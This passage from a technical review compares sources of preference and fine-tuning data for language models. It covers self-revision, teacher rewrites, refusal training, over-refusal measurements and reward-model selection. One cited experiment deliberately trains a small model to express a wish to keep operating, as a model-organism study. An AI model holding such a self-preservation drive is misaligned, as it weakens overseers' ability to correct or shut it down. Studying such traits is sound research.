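In principle, self-revision removes the need for an outside writer. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) comes fairly close to this with SFS-DPO, a method that works on single steps of a mathematics solution. The policy receives a problem, some correct steps and then a wrong one. The chosen continuation is a phrase that flags the mistake, followed by the corrected step. The rejected continuation is the next step of the faulty solution, which continues from the mistake without flagging it. In a variant called SFS-DPO-R, GPT-4o adds an explanation of the error between the flag and the correction.

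The method relies on outside sources more than its name suggests. All seven models trained on the same 8,416 examples, in which the corrected steps came from an existing dataset and the flags came from a fixed list of phrases. The comparison therefore measures how much a teacher's explanation helps, more than how much it helps to have the policy write its own correction.

The explanations added little to accuracy. Averaged over the seven models and four mathematics and science tests, accuracy was 56.8% before training, 59.2% after SFS-DPO and 59.5% with the explanations. An earlier method, Step-DPO, which trains the policy to prefer a correct next step to a wrong one, reached 58.2%. SFS-DPO began with the same training and added four epochs, so some of its one-point lead may come from training for longer.

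The pairs also allow an obvious shortcut. Every chosen continuation opens with a flag, and no rejected one does as long as the faulty solutions don't include flags for their own errors. A policy could then separate all the pairs by learning to write the flag, without learning any mathematics. The examples also never end in a correct step, so they don't show the policy when to leave a step alone.

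Controlled comparisons of DPO on self-revised and teacher-written responses are hard to find. In *TeachBack*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) make a related comparison. They give the policy the last part of a reference solution, describe it as optional working notes, and ask the policy to solve the problem from the beginning. The policy writes a new solution instead of editing a draft, but it does so in its own words with outside help. They then train the policy to prefer this solution to one it wrote without the notes, using a length-normalised version of the DPO loss.

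SPIN, a baseline for TeachBack, uses the reference solution as the chosen response. For a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, SPIN lowered the average mathematics score from 53.2% to 52.5%, while TeachBack raised it by 4.3 points. On logic puzzles, SPIN raised the score by 5.3 points and TeachBack by 6.1. This suggests that a model can learn more from its own version of a solution than from the original, at least in mathematics.

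However, TeachBack also keeps drawing new samples and adds a second loss that makes the solutions written with notes more like those written without them. A third method, PBSD, also uses solutions that the model wrote with access to the reference as the preferred responses, but doesn't have that second loss. It scored 0.4 points above SPIN in mathematics and 3.2 points below it on the puzzles. TeachBack's lead may therefore have little to do with who wrote the chosen solution.

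### Stronger traits from teachers, less damage from self-rewriting

A cleaner comparison of revisers exists for SFT. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to show either concern for animal welfare or a wish to keep operating. GPT-4.1 first answered a set of prompts. Then either GPT-4.1 or the Qwen model itself rewrote those answers to make the reasons for the trait more explicit, and the Qwen model was trained on the rewrites with SFT.

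GPT-4.1's rewrites produced the stronger trait in both cases, but they also caused a larger drop in scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In a follow-up, the model scored 73–74% before training, 67–69% after training on its own rewrites, and 57–60% after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 5. Teacher rewrites lowered the score whether GPT-4.1 or Qwen had written the first version, so the drop depended on which model did the rewriting.

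Rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the student's family, preserved the GPQA score about as well as the student's own rewrites, so a stronger teacher does not always cause this damage. de la Fuente and Conmy conclude that the damage depends on how close the text is to what the student would write, and it did increase as the text became less probable under the student. But they acknowledge that other differences between the teachers could be responsible. Qwen3.6-27B's rewrites also taught the animal welfare trait less strongly than GPT-4.1's, with scores of 1.65 and 2.03 out of 5 respectively. The loss of ability may also be narrow, since scores on a sample of MMLU questions did not clearly differ between training on the student's own rewrites and training on a teacher's.

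These results may not carry over to DPO, because DPO also lowers the probability of the draft, which partly offsets the effect on wording that the draft and rewrite share. Teacher habits that appear only in the rewrite would not be offset this way, and DPO could exaggerate them. However, the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes similar damage from human-written text in DPO, in a comparison with self-written refusals that the next section covers.

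### Errors that the model can't recognise

To correct a draft, a model has to detect the error, find its cause and produce a correct replacement. An example from the SFS-DPO experiment shows how it can fail after the first step. The problem is to find what percentage of the day a caretaker spends cleaning, given five eight-hour days to clean 80 classrooms at 15 minutes each. Qwen2-7B-SFT divided the total cleaning time by the length of one day and got 250%. It then described this answer as impossible but repeated the same calculation. After SFS-DPO-R training, it twice misidentified the multiplication by 100 as the error before it counted all five days and reached the correct answer of 50%.

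The model often fails to flag its mistakes. Even after SFS-DPO training, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct flagged only 33.2% of its incorrect steps, or 35.9% with the teacher's explanations. Two other self-correction methods flagged about half or more but gave less accurate answers, so a model can also flag faults too readily.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 40% of a policy's drafts are wrong, and that when revising them it notices a third of the errors and repairs half of those it notices. It would then correct about 7% of all drafts. If it also introduced errors into 5% of the correct drafts, another 3% of all drafts would become wrong. A developer who always marked the revision as chosen would therefore mislabel nearly a third of the pairs in which correctness changed. In the other 90% of pairs, correctness wouldn't change, and DPO would train the policy on whatever else the revision altered,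 such as tone or length.

The developer can reduce the first problem by having a judge compare each revision with its draft. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) shows the harm of labelling responses by origin, though with teacher-written responses. Always marking the teacher's response as chosen and the student's as rejected lowered the length-controlled win rate by 8.7 points against GPT-4o and 19.2 points against an older GPT-4. This is probably because the student's response was sometimes better, and increasingly often as training went on.

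Models can still improve their drafts a good deal by some measures. When Chen and colleagues asked a 3B Llama model trained only with SFT to revise its answers, its win rate against an older GPT-4 rose from 50.0% to 81.2%. After ReAlign, revision barely changed the win rate, which went from 84.2% to 83.9%. The researchers take this to mean that the model's first drafts were by then close to the best it could write. But ArmoRM judged these comparisons and had also ranked the training data. *From Lists to Emojis* found that ArmoRM strongly favours bold text, so some of the 31-point gain could come from formatting.

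Self-revision is more likely to help with faults the policy can check, such as a missed instruction or an impossible percentage, than with a fact it consistently gets wrong. If the policy assigns a higher probability to "the cold slows staling" than to "the cold speeds staling", asking it to review its answer about storing bread in the fridge will probably improve the wording but leave the error. Giving it a note that bread goes stale faster in the cold would let it correct the answer in its own words, but the correction would then depend on an outside source.

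## Refusal training with borrowed and self-written refusals

Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a convenient way to compare response sources, because the intended behaviour is simple and developers can keep the prompts fixed while changing who writes the refusals. The training fails if the model still complies with harmful requests or starts refusing harmless ones (over-refusal).

### Stock refusals and the model's own

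Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, compared two kinds of refusal while training Index-1.9B, a small Chinese and English model. According to the *Index SLM Technical Report*, the team first tried using a curated collection of human-written refusals as the chosen responses and the SFT model's own responses as the rejected ones. In the other method, the team instructed the SFT model to refuse through a system prompt and used its refusal as the chosen response.

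In the team's example, a user asks how to create a harmful computer virus. In the human-written refusal, the assistant apologises, says it can't answer for now and invites another question. In the model's refusal, the assistant declines to give any steps, explains that viruses damage systems and that spreading them is illegal, and suggests installing antivirus software, avoiding unknown links and backing up files.

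The two sources also differed in perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

The Index team found that the human-written refusals had high perplexity under the SFT model. Training on them made the model refuse too often and forget existing abilities, while training on the model's own refusals taught it to refuse unsafe requests without these side effects. But the team gives no perplexities, refusal rates or measurements of forgetting, and doesn't say how many of its 100,000 or more preference pairs concerned safety. Its only comparison of the model before and after DPO covers general tasks, where the average score rose from 2.295 to 2.318 out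 of 3. That comparison has no results for training on the human-written refusals.

The example also suggests a cause other than perplexity. The human-written refusal doesn't mention viruses, so it would fit any prompt. If the same few refusals are the chosen responses in thousands of pairs, the policy can widen the margins by making a few stock sentences more likely after any prompt, including harmless ones such as "How do I update my antivirus software?" The model's own refusal is specific to the request. A person could write a specific refusal too, so a fairer test would compare specific refusals from both sources.

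Borrowed refusals don't always increase over-refusal. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on English safety data they translated into Hausa. SFT on 3,000 translated refusals that people had corrected made the model refuse 40.5% of harmless requests, and DPO then reduced this to 11.0%.

However, DPO also removed most of the fluency that SFT had added, and a judge rated 94–95% of the resulting refusals as low quality. On every measure, the model ended up close to where it had been before any training. It had already refused all the harmful prompts then, apparently because its Hausa was so poor. DPO may therefore have undone SFT more than it taught the model when to refuse.

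### Seven sources of safety pairs

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of sources. They ran SFT on six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples per model. They then ran DPO for three epochs, with β at 0.1, on pairs for the same 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

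They tested each model on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the attack success rate is the share that scored 5. A second measure counts an attack as successful if the response contains no stock refusal phrase. The table gives averages over the six models, calculated from the paper's results. "Larger models" are Llama, Mixtral and Qwen models bigger than the policy. The pool of 11 includes the six policies, four larger models and GPT-4o.

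| Chosen / rejected response | Basis for the label | Attack success (GPT-4o) | Range across models | Attack success (phrases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's preferred response / policy's own | Source | 56.5% | 31–69% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o / policy's own | Source | 53.8% | 30–66% | 77.3% |
| Larger models / policy's own | Source | 54.8% | 33–69% | 85.0% |
| Best / worst from the six policies | Reward model | 28.3% | 3–45% | 63.2% |
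| Best / worst from the pool of 11 | Reward model | 22.2% | 4–39% | 36.3% |
| Dataset's original pairs | People | 25.7% | 4–41% | 73.7% |
| Best / worst of the policy's own | Reward model | 14.3% | 1–29% | 54.2% |

As scored by GPT-4o, training on the policy's own pairs gave the lowest attack success rate for all six models. The rate was 10 to 15 points lower than with the pool of 11 for three models, but only two or three points (two or three prompts) lower for the other three. Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs and report the same pattern with prompts from HH.

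The dataset's original pairs make that conclusion less certain. People chose between the responses in SafeRLHF, but language models other than the policy wrote both. After training on these pairs, attack success averaged 25.7%. When Wang and colleagues kept the preferred responses but replaced the rejected ones with the policy's own, average attack success rose to 56.5%. Preferred responses from other models therefore can't fully explain the higher attack success.

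Either a mismatch between writers or bad labels could explain the rise. In the first three rows, the policy's response was always labelled as the rejected one, and nobody checked whether it was worse. The policies had already been trained on 50,000 safety examples, so some of their responses were presumably good refusals, which DPO would have made less likely. In the other four rows, people or a reward model compared the responses, and attack success was at most about half as high.

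Wang and colleagues describe a version in which a reward model picks the better of GPT-4o's response and the policy's own. Testing this version would help separate the two explanations, but their full table of safety results doesn't include it. The table also has no results for the models before DPO, so it doesn't show whether the worst pairs made the models less safe or failed to make them safer.

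The two measures of attack success also give different results. The pool of 11 did best by the phrase count, beating the policy's own pairs on five models and tying on the sixth. After one Mistral model was trained on its own pairs, 68% of its responses contained no stock refusal phrase, but GPT-4o rated only 3% of all its responses as fully harmful. Some of the other responses without a stock phrase may be refusals in different words, and others may be vague or off-topic. Wang and colleagues didn't test harmless requests, so their results can't confirm the Index team's claim about over-refusal.

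A score of 5 doesn't necessarily mean that a response is dangerous in practice. One request was for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities. Llama 2 models trained on three of the sources described what such a script should do without writing any code, and GPT-4o gave all three responses the maximum score. The model trained on its own pairs called the request inappropriate and referred the user to the terms of service.

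### General benchmarks

In separate runs, Wang and colleagues trained the same six models on pairs for 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and tested them on five general benchmarks. Each model's average score varied by no more than two points across the seven sources. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, averaged 56% with larger models' responses, 57% with the dataset's preferred response against its own, and 58% with each of the other five.

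These averages show little sign of the improvement in general performance that the paper's abstract attributes to data from several models. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, all six models scored 4 to 11 points higher with GPT-4o's responses as the chosen ones than with their own pairs. One Mistral model, however, scored 37% on MMLU with GPT-4o's responses, compared with 43% with its own.

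Because these runs used different prompts from the safety runs, they don't show whether refusal training itself damaged general abilities.

### How easily a classifier separates the responses

Wang and colleagues suspected that the policies were learning to recognise who wrote a response. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the policy wrote the rejected ones, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, leaving little gradient for the rest of training. The loss fell slowly when the policy wrote both responses.

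They then trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of a text, to score chosen responses 1 and rejected ones 0. On the GPT-4o pairs, nearly all the scores were close to the correct value. On the policy's own pairs, the scores of the two groups overlapped. Across all the models and sources, attack success was lowest when the pairs were moderately hard for the classifier to separate. Wang and colleagues suggest that pairs too easy to separate let the policy rely on style, while pairs too hard to separate contain little information about safety.

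For refusals, though, easy separation can also be a good sign. "I can't help with that" is easy to tell from "Here are the steps", and the developer wants the policy to learn this difference. The classifier's accuracy alone doesn't show whether it relied on the refusal or on the writer's style. The easily separated GPT-4o pairs also had unchecked labels, which could have raised attack success on their own.

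Wang and colleagues tried to find the responsible feature but did not succeed. They started from pairs of the dataset's preferred response and the policy's own, which gave an attack success rate of 51%. The rate was 49% when they matched the average lengths of the two sides, 60% when they removed speaker labels, list symbols and other stray formatting, and 53% when they kept only pairs whose two responses were equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 test prompts, each figure is uncertain by about ten points either way, so none of these changes had a clear effect. All three also kept the policy's response as the rejected one in every pair, so they did not correct any bad labels.

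### Near-perfect training accuracy without refusals

Self-written refusals can also fail to change a model's behaviour. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to use DPO to make a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. Two attempts used other people's preference data. In the third, the model wrote both the chosen response, a good refusal, and the rejected response, its usual harmful answer.

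A run of 24 steps on these on-policy pairs had almost no effect. After a second run of 153 steps at twice the learning rate, the policy ranked nearly 100% of the pairs correctly, with an average margin of 1.03. However, it still refused none of 16 new harmful requests and none of four from its training data.

Menezes and colleagues call this margin of 1.03 perfect, but a pair at that margin still has about half its starting gradient weight, so a longer run would have changed the policy further. Training had already made a typical refusal about 4,900 times more probable, since the refusals' average implicit reward was 0.85, which is a log-ratio of 8.5 at a β of 0.1.

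That can happen even if the model never refuses, because DPO scores text that already exists. For each token, the policy receives all the earlier tokens of the stored response, even if it would never have written them itself (this is called teacher forcing). The loss depends on the response's total log-probability, not on which tokens contributed to it. When the model answers a user, however, it has to choose the first token before the later ones matter. The invented figures below reproduce the reported margin for a model that usually starts its answers to harmful requests with "Sure".

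| Text | Log-probability before | Log-probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" as the first word | −6.9 (0.1%) | −3.9 (2%) | +3.0 |
| Rest of the refusal, given "Sorry" | −20.0 | −14.5 | +5.5 |
| Whole refusal | −26.9 | −18.4 | +8.5 |
| Whole harmful answer | −40.0 | −41.8 | −1.8 |

The margin is 0.1 × (8.5 + 1.8) = 1.03, and the policy ranks the pair correctly. But "Sorry" still has only a 2% chance of being the first word. If the model always picks the most likely word, it will say "Sure" every time, as before. Even if it samples at random, there is about a 72% chance that none of 16 answers will be a refusal.

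Low perplexity doesn't rule this problem out. If every token in a 100-token refusal has a probability of 50%, its perplexity is 2.0. Lowering the first token's probability to 0.1% raises the perplexity only to 2.1, even though the model would almost never start the refusal. Refusals that a model wrote because it was instructed to refuse could easily have such an unlikely first token. Menezes and colleagues don't explain how they obtained refusals from a model that otherwise complied.

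The starting point may also explain why self-written pairs worked for Wang and colleagues. Their models had already had safety training, so the samples probably included refusals, and DPO only had to make them more common. The Manacá model almost never refused before DPO, so it had to start doing so during training.

The test was very small, with one model and two runs. By the method Menezes and colleagues use for their larger tests, the 95% confidence interval extends to 19% for no refusals in 16 attempts and to 49% for none in four. DPO could therefore have produced occasional refusals that the test missed. The test is less likely to have missed a large change, since a similarly small test detected one after SFT on refusals. According to Hugging Face's *Manacá-1B-Instruct*, the model card for this first version, SFT raised the refusal rate on new harmful requests from 0% to 75%, and over-refusal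 from 2.9% to 8.8%.

For the second version of the model, Menezes and colleagues kept the refusals in the SFT data fixed and varied only the share of ordinary instructions. Raising that share from 10% to 50% cut over-refusal from 11 to 2 of 34 harmless requests, while refusals of harmful requests fell from 16 to 14 of 16. Over-refusal can therefore depend heavily on training data other than the refusals. The Index team doesn't say whether its two sets of refusals came with the same mixture of other pairs.

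## Experiments in which better outside responses win

Several of the experiments so far were poor tests of outside responses, because a weaker model wrote the responses, they repeated stock phrases, or nobody had checked their labels. Pan and colleagues instead scored every response with a reward model before training. They argue that the quality of the chosen response matters more than the size of the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses, or whether the policy wrote either of them.

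### Good responses that appear in no pair

Their case includes a theorem that if a high-reward response appears in none of the pairs, a step of gradient descent on the DPO loss leaves its probability unchanged. So if none of the sampled responses attributes stale bread to starch, training on them does not directly make the policy more likely to give that answer.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, develop the same theory for responses that do appear. (Two of them also worked on Pan and colleagues' paper, so the two results aren't independent.) They compare P_w(y), the true chance that response y beats the responses it meets in the data, with P_θ(y), the chance that the policy's current implicit rewards imply. A training step of size α changes the implicit reward by about

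$$\Delta\hat r(x,y)\approx 2\alpha\,\big[P_w(y)-P_\theta(y)\big]\,p(x,y)\left(\frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial\theta}\right)^2$$

where p(x,y) is how often the prompt and response occur together. All implicit rewards start at zero, so P_θ starts at 50% for every response. A response that wins 90% of its comparisons therefore gains probability, and one that wins 30% loses it.

How often a response wins depends on what it is compared with. "It dries out" might win 90% of the time against answers that blame the yeast, and DPO would then reinforce it. If half its comparisons were instead against the starch answer, and it lost 90% of those, its average would drop to 50% and the first step would neither reinforce nor discourage it. Good outside responses can therefore help both by giving the policy something better to learn and by showing that its usual answer is weak.

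Both theorems assume that training can change one response's probability without affecting any other. Real networks share parameters across responses, and Kim and colleagues observed the effects in their experiments. A training step on a single pair also raised the probability of another response similar in meaning to the chosen one. With many pairs, they saw likelihood displacement in many chosen responses. A policy can therefore learn something about starch from related pairs, even if no pair contains the exact answer.

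Kim and colleagues recommend both adding high-quality responses to the data and training in rounds, so that the reference model and the samples improve together. Neither recommendation requires an outside writer if the policy can produce good responses itself.

### Varying the chosen and rejected responses separately

Pan and colleagues experimented on the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, using 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a public collection of conversations. For each prompt they gathered five responses from the datasets and from Mistral models, and ranked them by reward. They then changed either the preferred or the rejected response, one at a time. The table gives the UltraFeedback results, each an average of three runs. AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates.

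| Chosen / rejected | Average reward | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Low / worst | −4.9 / −8.5 | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| Medium / worst | −4.2 / −8.5 | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| High / worst | −3.2 / −8.5 | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Best / worst | −0.9 / −8.5 | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
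| Best / low | −0.9 / −4.9 | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best / medium | −0.9 / −4.2 | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best / high | −0.9 / −3.2 | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best raised the win rate by 10.7 points. Worsening the rejected response from high to worst raised it by only 2.9 points, although the reward changed by more. Per point of reward, changing the chosen response had about five times the effect of changing the rejected one.

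Improving the chosen response also widens the reward gap between it and the rejected one, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. When they kept the chosen responses the same and changed the rejected ones, widening the gap from 1.3 to 4.5 points of reward raised the win rate by only 0.8. When they held the gap at about 3.5 and improved the chosen responses by 2.2 points of reward, the win rate rose by 8.7.

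The rejected response still had some effect. Pan and colleagues report no consistent trend when they varied it, and this is true on Open Assistant 2. On UltraFeedback, however, the scores on AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval rose at every step as the rejected response got worse. The low/worst pairs also produced over half of the total gain on AlpacaEval 2, which suggests that a model can learn a good deal from the contrast between two mediocre responses, as the delta learning hypothesis predicts. But Pan and colleagues don't report how the policy's own responses scored, so even the "low" responses may have been better than what the policy usually wrote.

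The reward model may have ranked some responses higher for their length or formatting, or because one particular model wrote them. The length correction accounts only for length. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K, which are harder to improve through style alone, rose by 3.4 and 1.1 points between low/worst and best/worst.

Scoring the responses afresh also avoids relying on existing datasets' labels, which may be unreliable. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found in *When Data Is the Algorithm* that a reward model agreed with the existing label on only 70–80% of pairs in four open datasets, including UltraFeedback. The reward model could be at fault, but Pan and colleagues, comparing a reward model with a language-model judge on UltraFeedback, found that the two disagreed on 10,000 prompts and got better results from the reward model's selections. Experiments that used UltraFeedback's original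 labels may therefore have underestimated the benefit of outside responses.

### When DPO resembles supervised fine-tuning

Pan and colleagues also analysed online DPO in which a strong writer supplies fixed chosen responses and the current policy writes a new rejected response at each step. They argue that training this way is almost the same as SFT on the chosen responses.

While the margin m is small, the gradient weight σ(−m) is roughly 1/2 − m/4. The constant part applies equally to every rejected response, and its effect averages to zero over the policy's own samples:

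$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Intuitively, pushing down every response in proportion to how often the policy writes it changes nothing, because the probabilities must still sum to 1. What remains is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\left[-\mathbb E_{y_w}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

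The first term is the SFT loss, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In tests that used the best responses as the chosen ones, online DPO and SFT scored within 1.8 points of each other on every benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2, with UltraFeedback prompts, online DPO scored 37.6% and SFT scored 35.8%.

The argument doesn't extend to ordinary DPO, because its stored rejected responses stop matching what the current model would generate, and the average above is then no longer zero. The approximation also fails as the margin grows. At a margin of 2 it gives a weight of zero, but the true weight is 0.12.

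Pan and colleagues' own results show that stored rejected responses can help. Ordinary DPO on the best/worst pairs scored 64.8 on MMLU, 77.4 on IFEval and 62.2 on TruthfulQA, while online DPO with the same chosen responses scored 62.0, 74.5 and 58.0. Copying good responses was enough for most of the gain on AlpacaEval 2, but not for the gains on these three benchmarks. Stored rejected responses can also do harm, as when D'Oosterlinck and colleagues contrasted GPT-4 Turbo's answers with Llama's drafts.

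### Mixing in the policy's own samples

Pan and colleagues then changed 10% or 20% of the UltraFeedback pairs to include an on-policy response. The SFT model generated eight answers to the prompt in each of these pairs, and the reward model picked the best. If this answer beat the existing chosen response, it took its place, and the old chosen response became the rejected one. Otherwise, the new answer became the rejected response.

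When the chosen responses were the best outside ones, changing 10% of the pairs raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, the highest in the paper. GSM8K rose by 1.4 points, while TruthfulQA fell by 1.9. With poorer chosen responses, the win rate rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Changing 20% of the pairs was no better in either case. Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data adds to good outside responses but can't make up for bad ones.

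The smaller gain may be overstated, because its baseline has the scores of the low/worst run but the average reward of the medium responses. Against the medium/worst run, the gain is 1.0. The paper also reports the same average reward for the chosen responses with and without on-policy data, which suggests that the policy's samples mostly served as rejected responses. If so, the experiment is better evidence for using the policy's samples as rejected responses than as chosen ones.

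Li and Khashabi (2025) compared the two sources directly in *SIMPLEMIX*. They trained the same Tülu checkpoint and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on equal numbers of pairs, made from outside responses, from the model's own samples, or from both sources with equal probability. The same reward model picked the chosen and rejected responses in every case, so neither source had a labelling advantage. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. HelpSteer2 is another preference dataset.

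| Model | Dataset | Before DPO | Outside | Own | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | UltraFeedback | 8.5% | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | HelpSteer2 | 8.5% | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | UltraFeedback | 24.4% | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | HelpSteer2 | 24.4% | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |

Outside pairs and the model's own pairs scored within a point of each other every time, and the mixture beat both. Its average advantage of 6.03 points in the abstract is for Tülu alone, and the average for Llama is 3.0 points. The mixture also had the highest average on eight other benchmarks in all four settings, beating the better single source by up to about a point.

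Pan and colleagues' outside pairs did far better from the same checkpoint, with the same reward model and many of the same kinds of prompts. Higher-quality chosen responses can't fully explain this, since even their low/worst pairs reached 25.8%. Pan and colleagues also trained for two epochs instead of one, generated the test answers differently, and had a model that scored 12.7% before DPO rather than 8.5%. Their results therefore don't show that outside responses would have beaten Tülu's own samples in Li and Khashabi's setup.

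Li and Khashabi also found that the better source depended on the task. Llama had higher AlpacaEval 2 win rates when trained on its own samples than when trained on outside pairs in mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (7.0), but lower ones in creative writing (2.9) and personal recommendations (3.3). They suggest that a model's own samples help most on tasks with right or wrong answers, and outside responses help where people's tastes differ.

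However, each category covers only a small share of AlpacaEval 2's prompts. In a category of 50 prompts, the standard error of each win rate would be about six percentage points. The judge also scored the mathematics answers by preference, without checking them against correct solutions. Length seems an unlikely explanation, because neither source gained an advantage as the answers got longer.

### Teacher and student responses in one pool

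Direct Nash Optimization, an iterative form of DPO, compares outside responses with those of the model being trained on every prompt. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* tests it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and an early Mistral 7B. In each of three rounds, the model being trained writes five responses to each prompt. GPT-4o writes a sixth and scores all six from 0 to 6.

An answer that scores at least 5 becomes the chosen response in pairs with any answer that scores at least two points lower. A one-point gap is enough when a student's answer beats the teacher's, because the teacher, GPT-4o, tends to score its own answers highly. The student then trains on these pairs and some from earlier rounds with the DPO loss, and becomes the reference model for the next round. The table shows how the student's and teacher's answers compared at the start of each round.

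| Student and round | Teacher's average score | Student's average score | Pairs where the teacher beat the student | Pairs where the student beat the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 | 4.86 | 3.28 | 25,093 | 2,373 |
| Llama, 2 | 4.42 | 4.43 | 12,852 | 11,342 |
| Llama, 3 | 4.26 | 4.52 | 6,057 | 7,602 |
| Mistral, 1 | 5.03 | 3.48 | 42,576 | 2,273 |
| Mistral, 2 | 4.63 | 3.93 | 20,450 | 5,518 |
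| Mistral, 3 | 4.66 | 4.13 | 6,268 | 2,581 |

Llama's answers caught up with GPT-4o's after one round, but Mistral's never did. The last column slightly overstates the students' progress because of the easier one-point rule. Each round also used different prompts, and GPT-4o scored the six answers side by side, so the fall in GPT-4o's scores could reflect harder prompts or better answers from the students. In the main runs, Llama's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% over the three rounds, and Mistral's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%.

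A separate set of runs on Llama tested the value of the teacher's answers. Training without them lowered the length-controlled win rate from 43.9% to 37.0%, which was 5.3 points above the untrained model. But the plain win rate fell by only 0.9 points, and against an older GPT-4 it rose by 1.9 points. The model trained with the teacher's answers wrote answers averaging 5,324 characters, about twice as long as those of the model trained without them. The length correction raised its win rate from 41.8% to 43.9%, although such a correction would normally lower the score of a model this wordy. The benefit of the teacher's answers therefore depends heavily on whether the correction works for such long answers, which the researchers did not check.

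The evidence is a little stronger for using both pairs in which the teacher's answer wins and pairs in which the student's does. When the researchers kept only the pairs the teacher won, the length-controlled win rate fell by 5.9 points and the plain win rate by 3.2. This removed the student's good answers from the preferred responses, but it also changed the number of pairs, and each result comes from a single run.

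GPT-4o wrote the outside responses, scored the candidates and judged the finished models, so some of the gain could come from the models sounding more like GPT-4o. When Llama 3.1 70B scored the candidates instead, Llama 8B kept 62% of its length-controlled gain. But GPT-4o still judged the results, and the researchers did not record which model had written the outside responses in those runs.

### Whether the better source depends on the starting model

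A possible explanation for these differing results is that outside responses help when the policy rarely writes a good one, and its own samples help once it often does. A related account divides alignment into two stages, a first that instils preferences and benefits from diverse data, and a second that refines them and benefits from high-quality data. In its experiments, on-policy data was about three times as effective as a fixed dataset for Llama 3, but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. The account includes an algorithm for finding the boundary between the stages, and was tested on five models and two training methods, one of them DPO.

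The proposal is easier to test one prompt at a time. Suppose each sample has a probability p of being good. Then n independent samples include both a good and a bad response with probability

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

If each sample has probability p of being correct, the chance that five samples include both a correct and an incorrect response is 5% when p is 1%, 94% when p is 50% and 23% when p is 95%. A model that nearly always succeeds therefore gives the ranker fewer mistakes to reject. When p is 1%, drawing 64 samples instead of five raises the chance from 5% to 47%, so the point at which a policy's own samples become useful also depends on how many the developer can draw. That point varies by subject too, and the same policy may be past it for simple arithmetic but well short of it for the chemistry of bread.

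The table compares the proposal with results from this section and earlier ones.

| Result | Does it fit? | Other explanations or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' small models usually gained more from strong models' responses than from their own | Yes | SFT on strong responses came first only in the runs with outside responses |
| In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Llama's answers overtook GPT-4o's | Partly | The scores show which answers GPT-4o preferred, not which ones taught the model more |
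| For Li and Khashabi, Llama's own pairs did better in mathematics and coding | Unclear | They don't report how often Llama's samples succeeded in each category |
| On UltraFeedback, own pairs were slightly better for the weaker Tülu and slightly worse for Llama | No | Both differences were under one point |
| Geng and colleagues improved models with pairs from weaker models | No | The contrast within each pair can teach something even when neither response is better than the policy's |
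| Tajwar and colleagues found fresh samples most useful when good tokens were rare | Not a test | They compared fresh samples with stale ones, not with a stronger writer's responses |
| In *CROCO*, EuroLLM gained slightly more from its own pairs | Not a test | The outside model was weaker |

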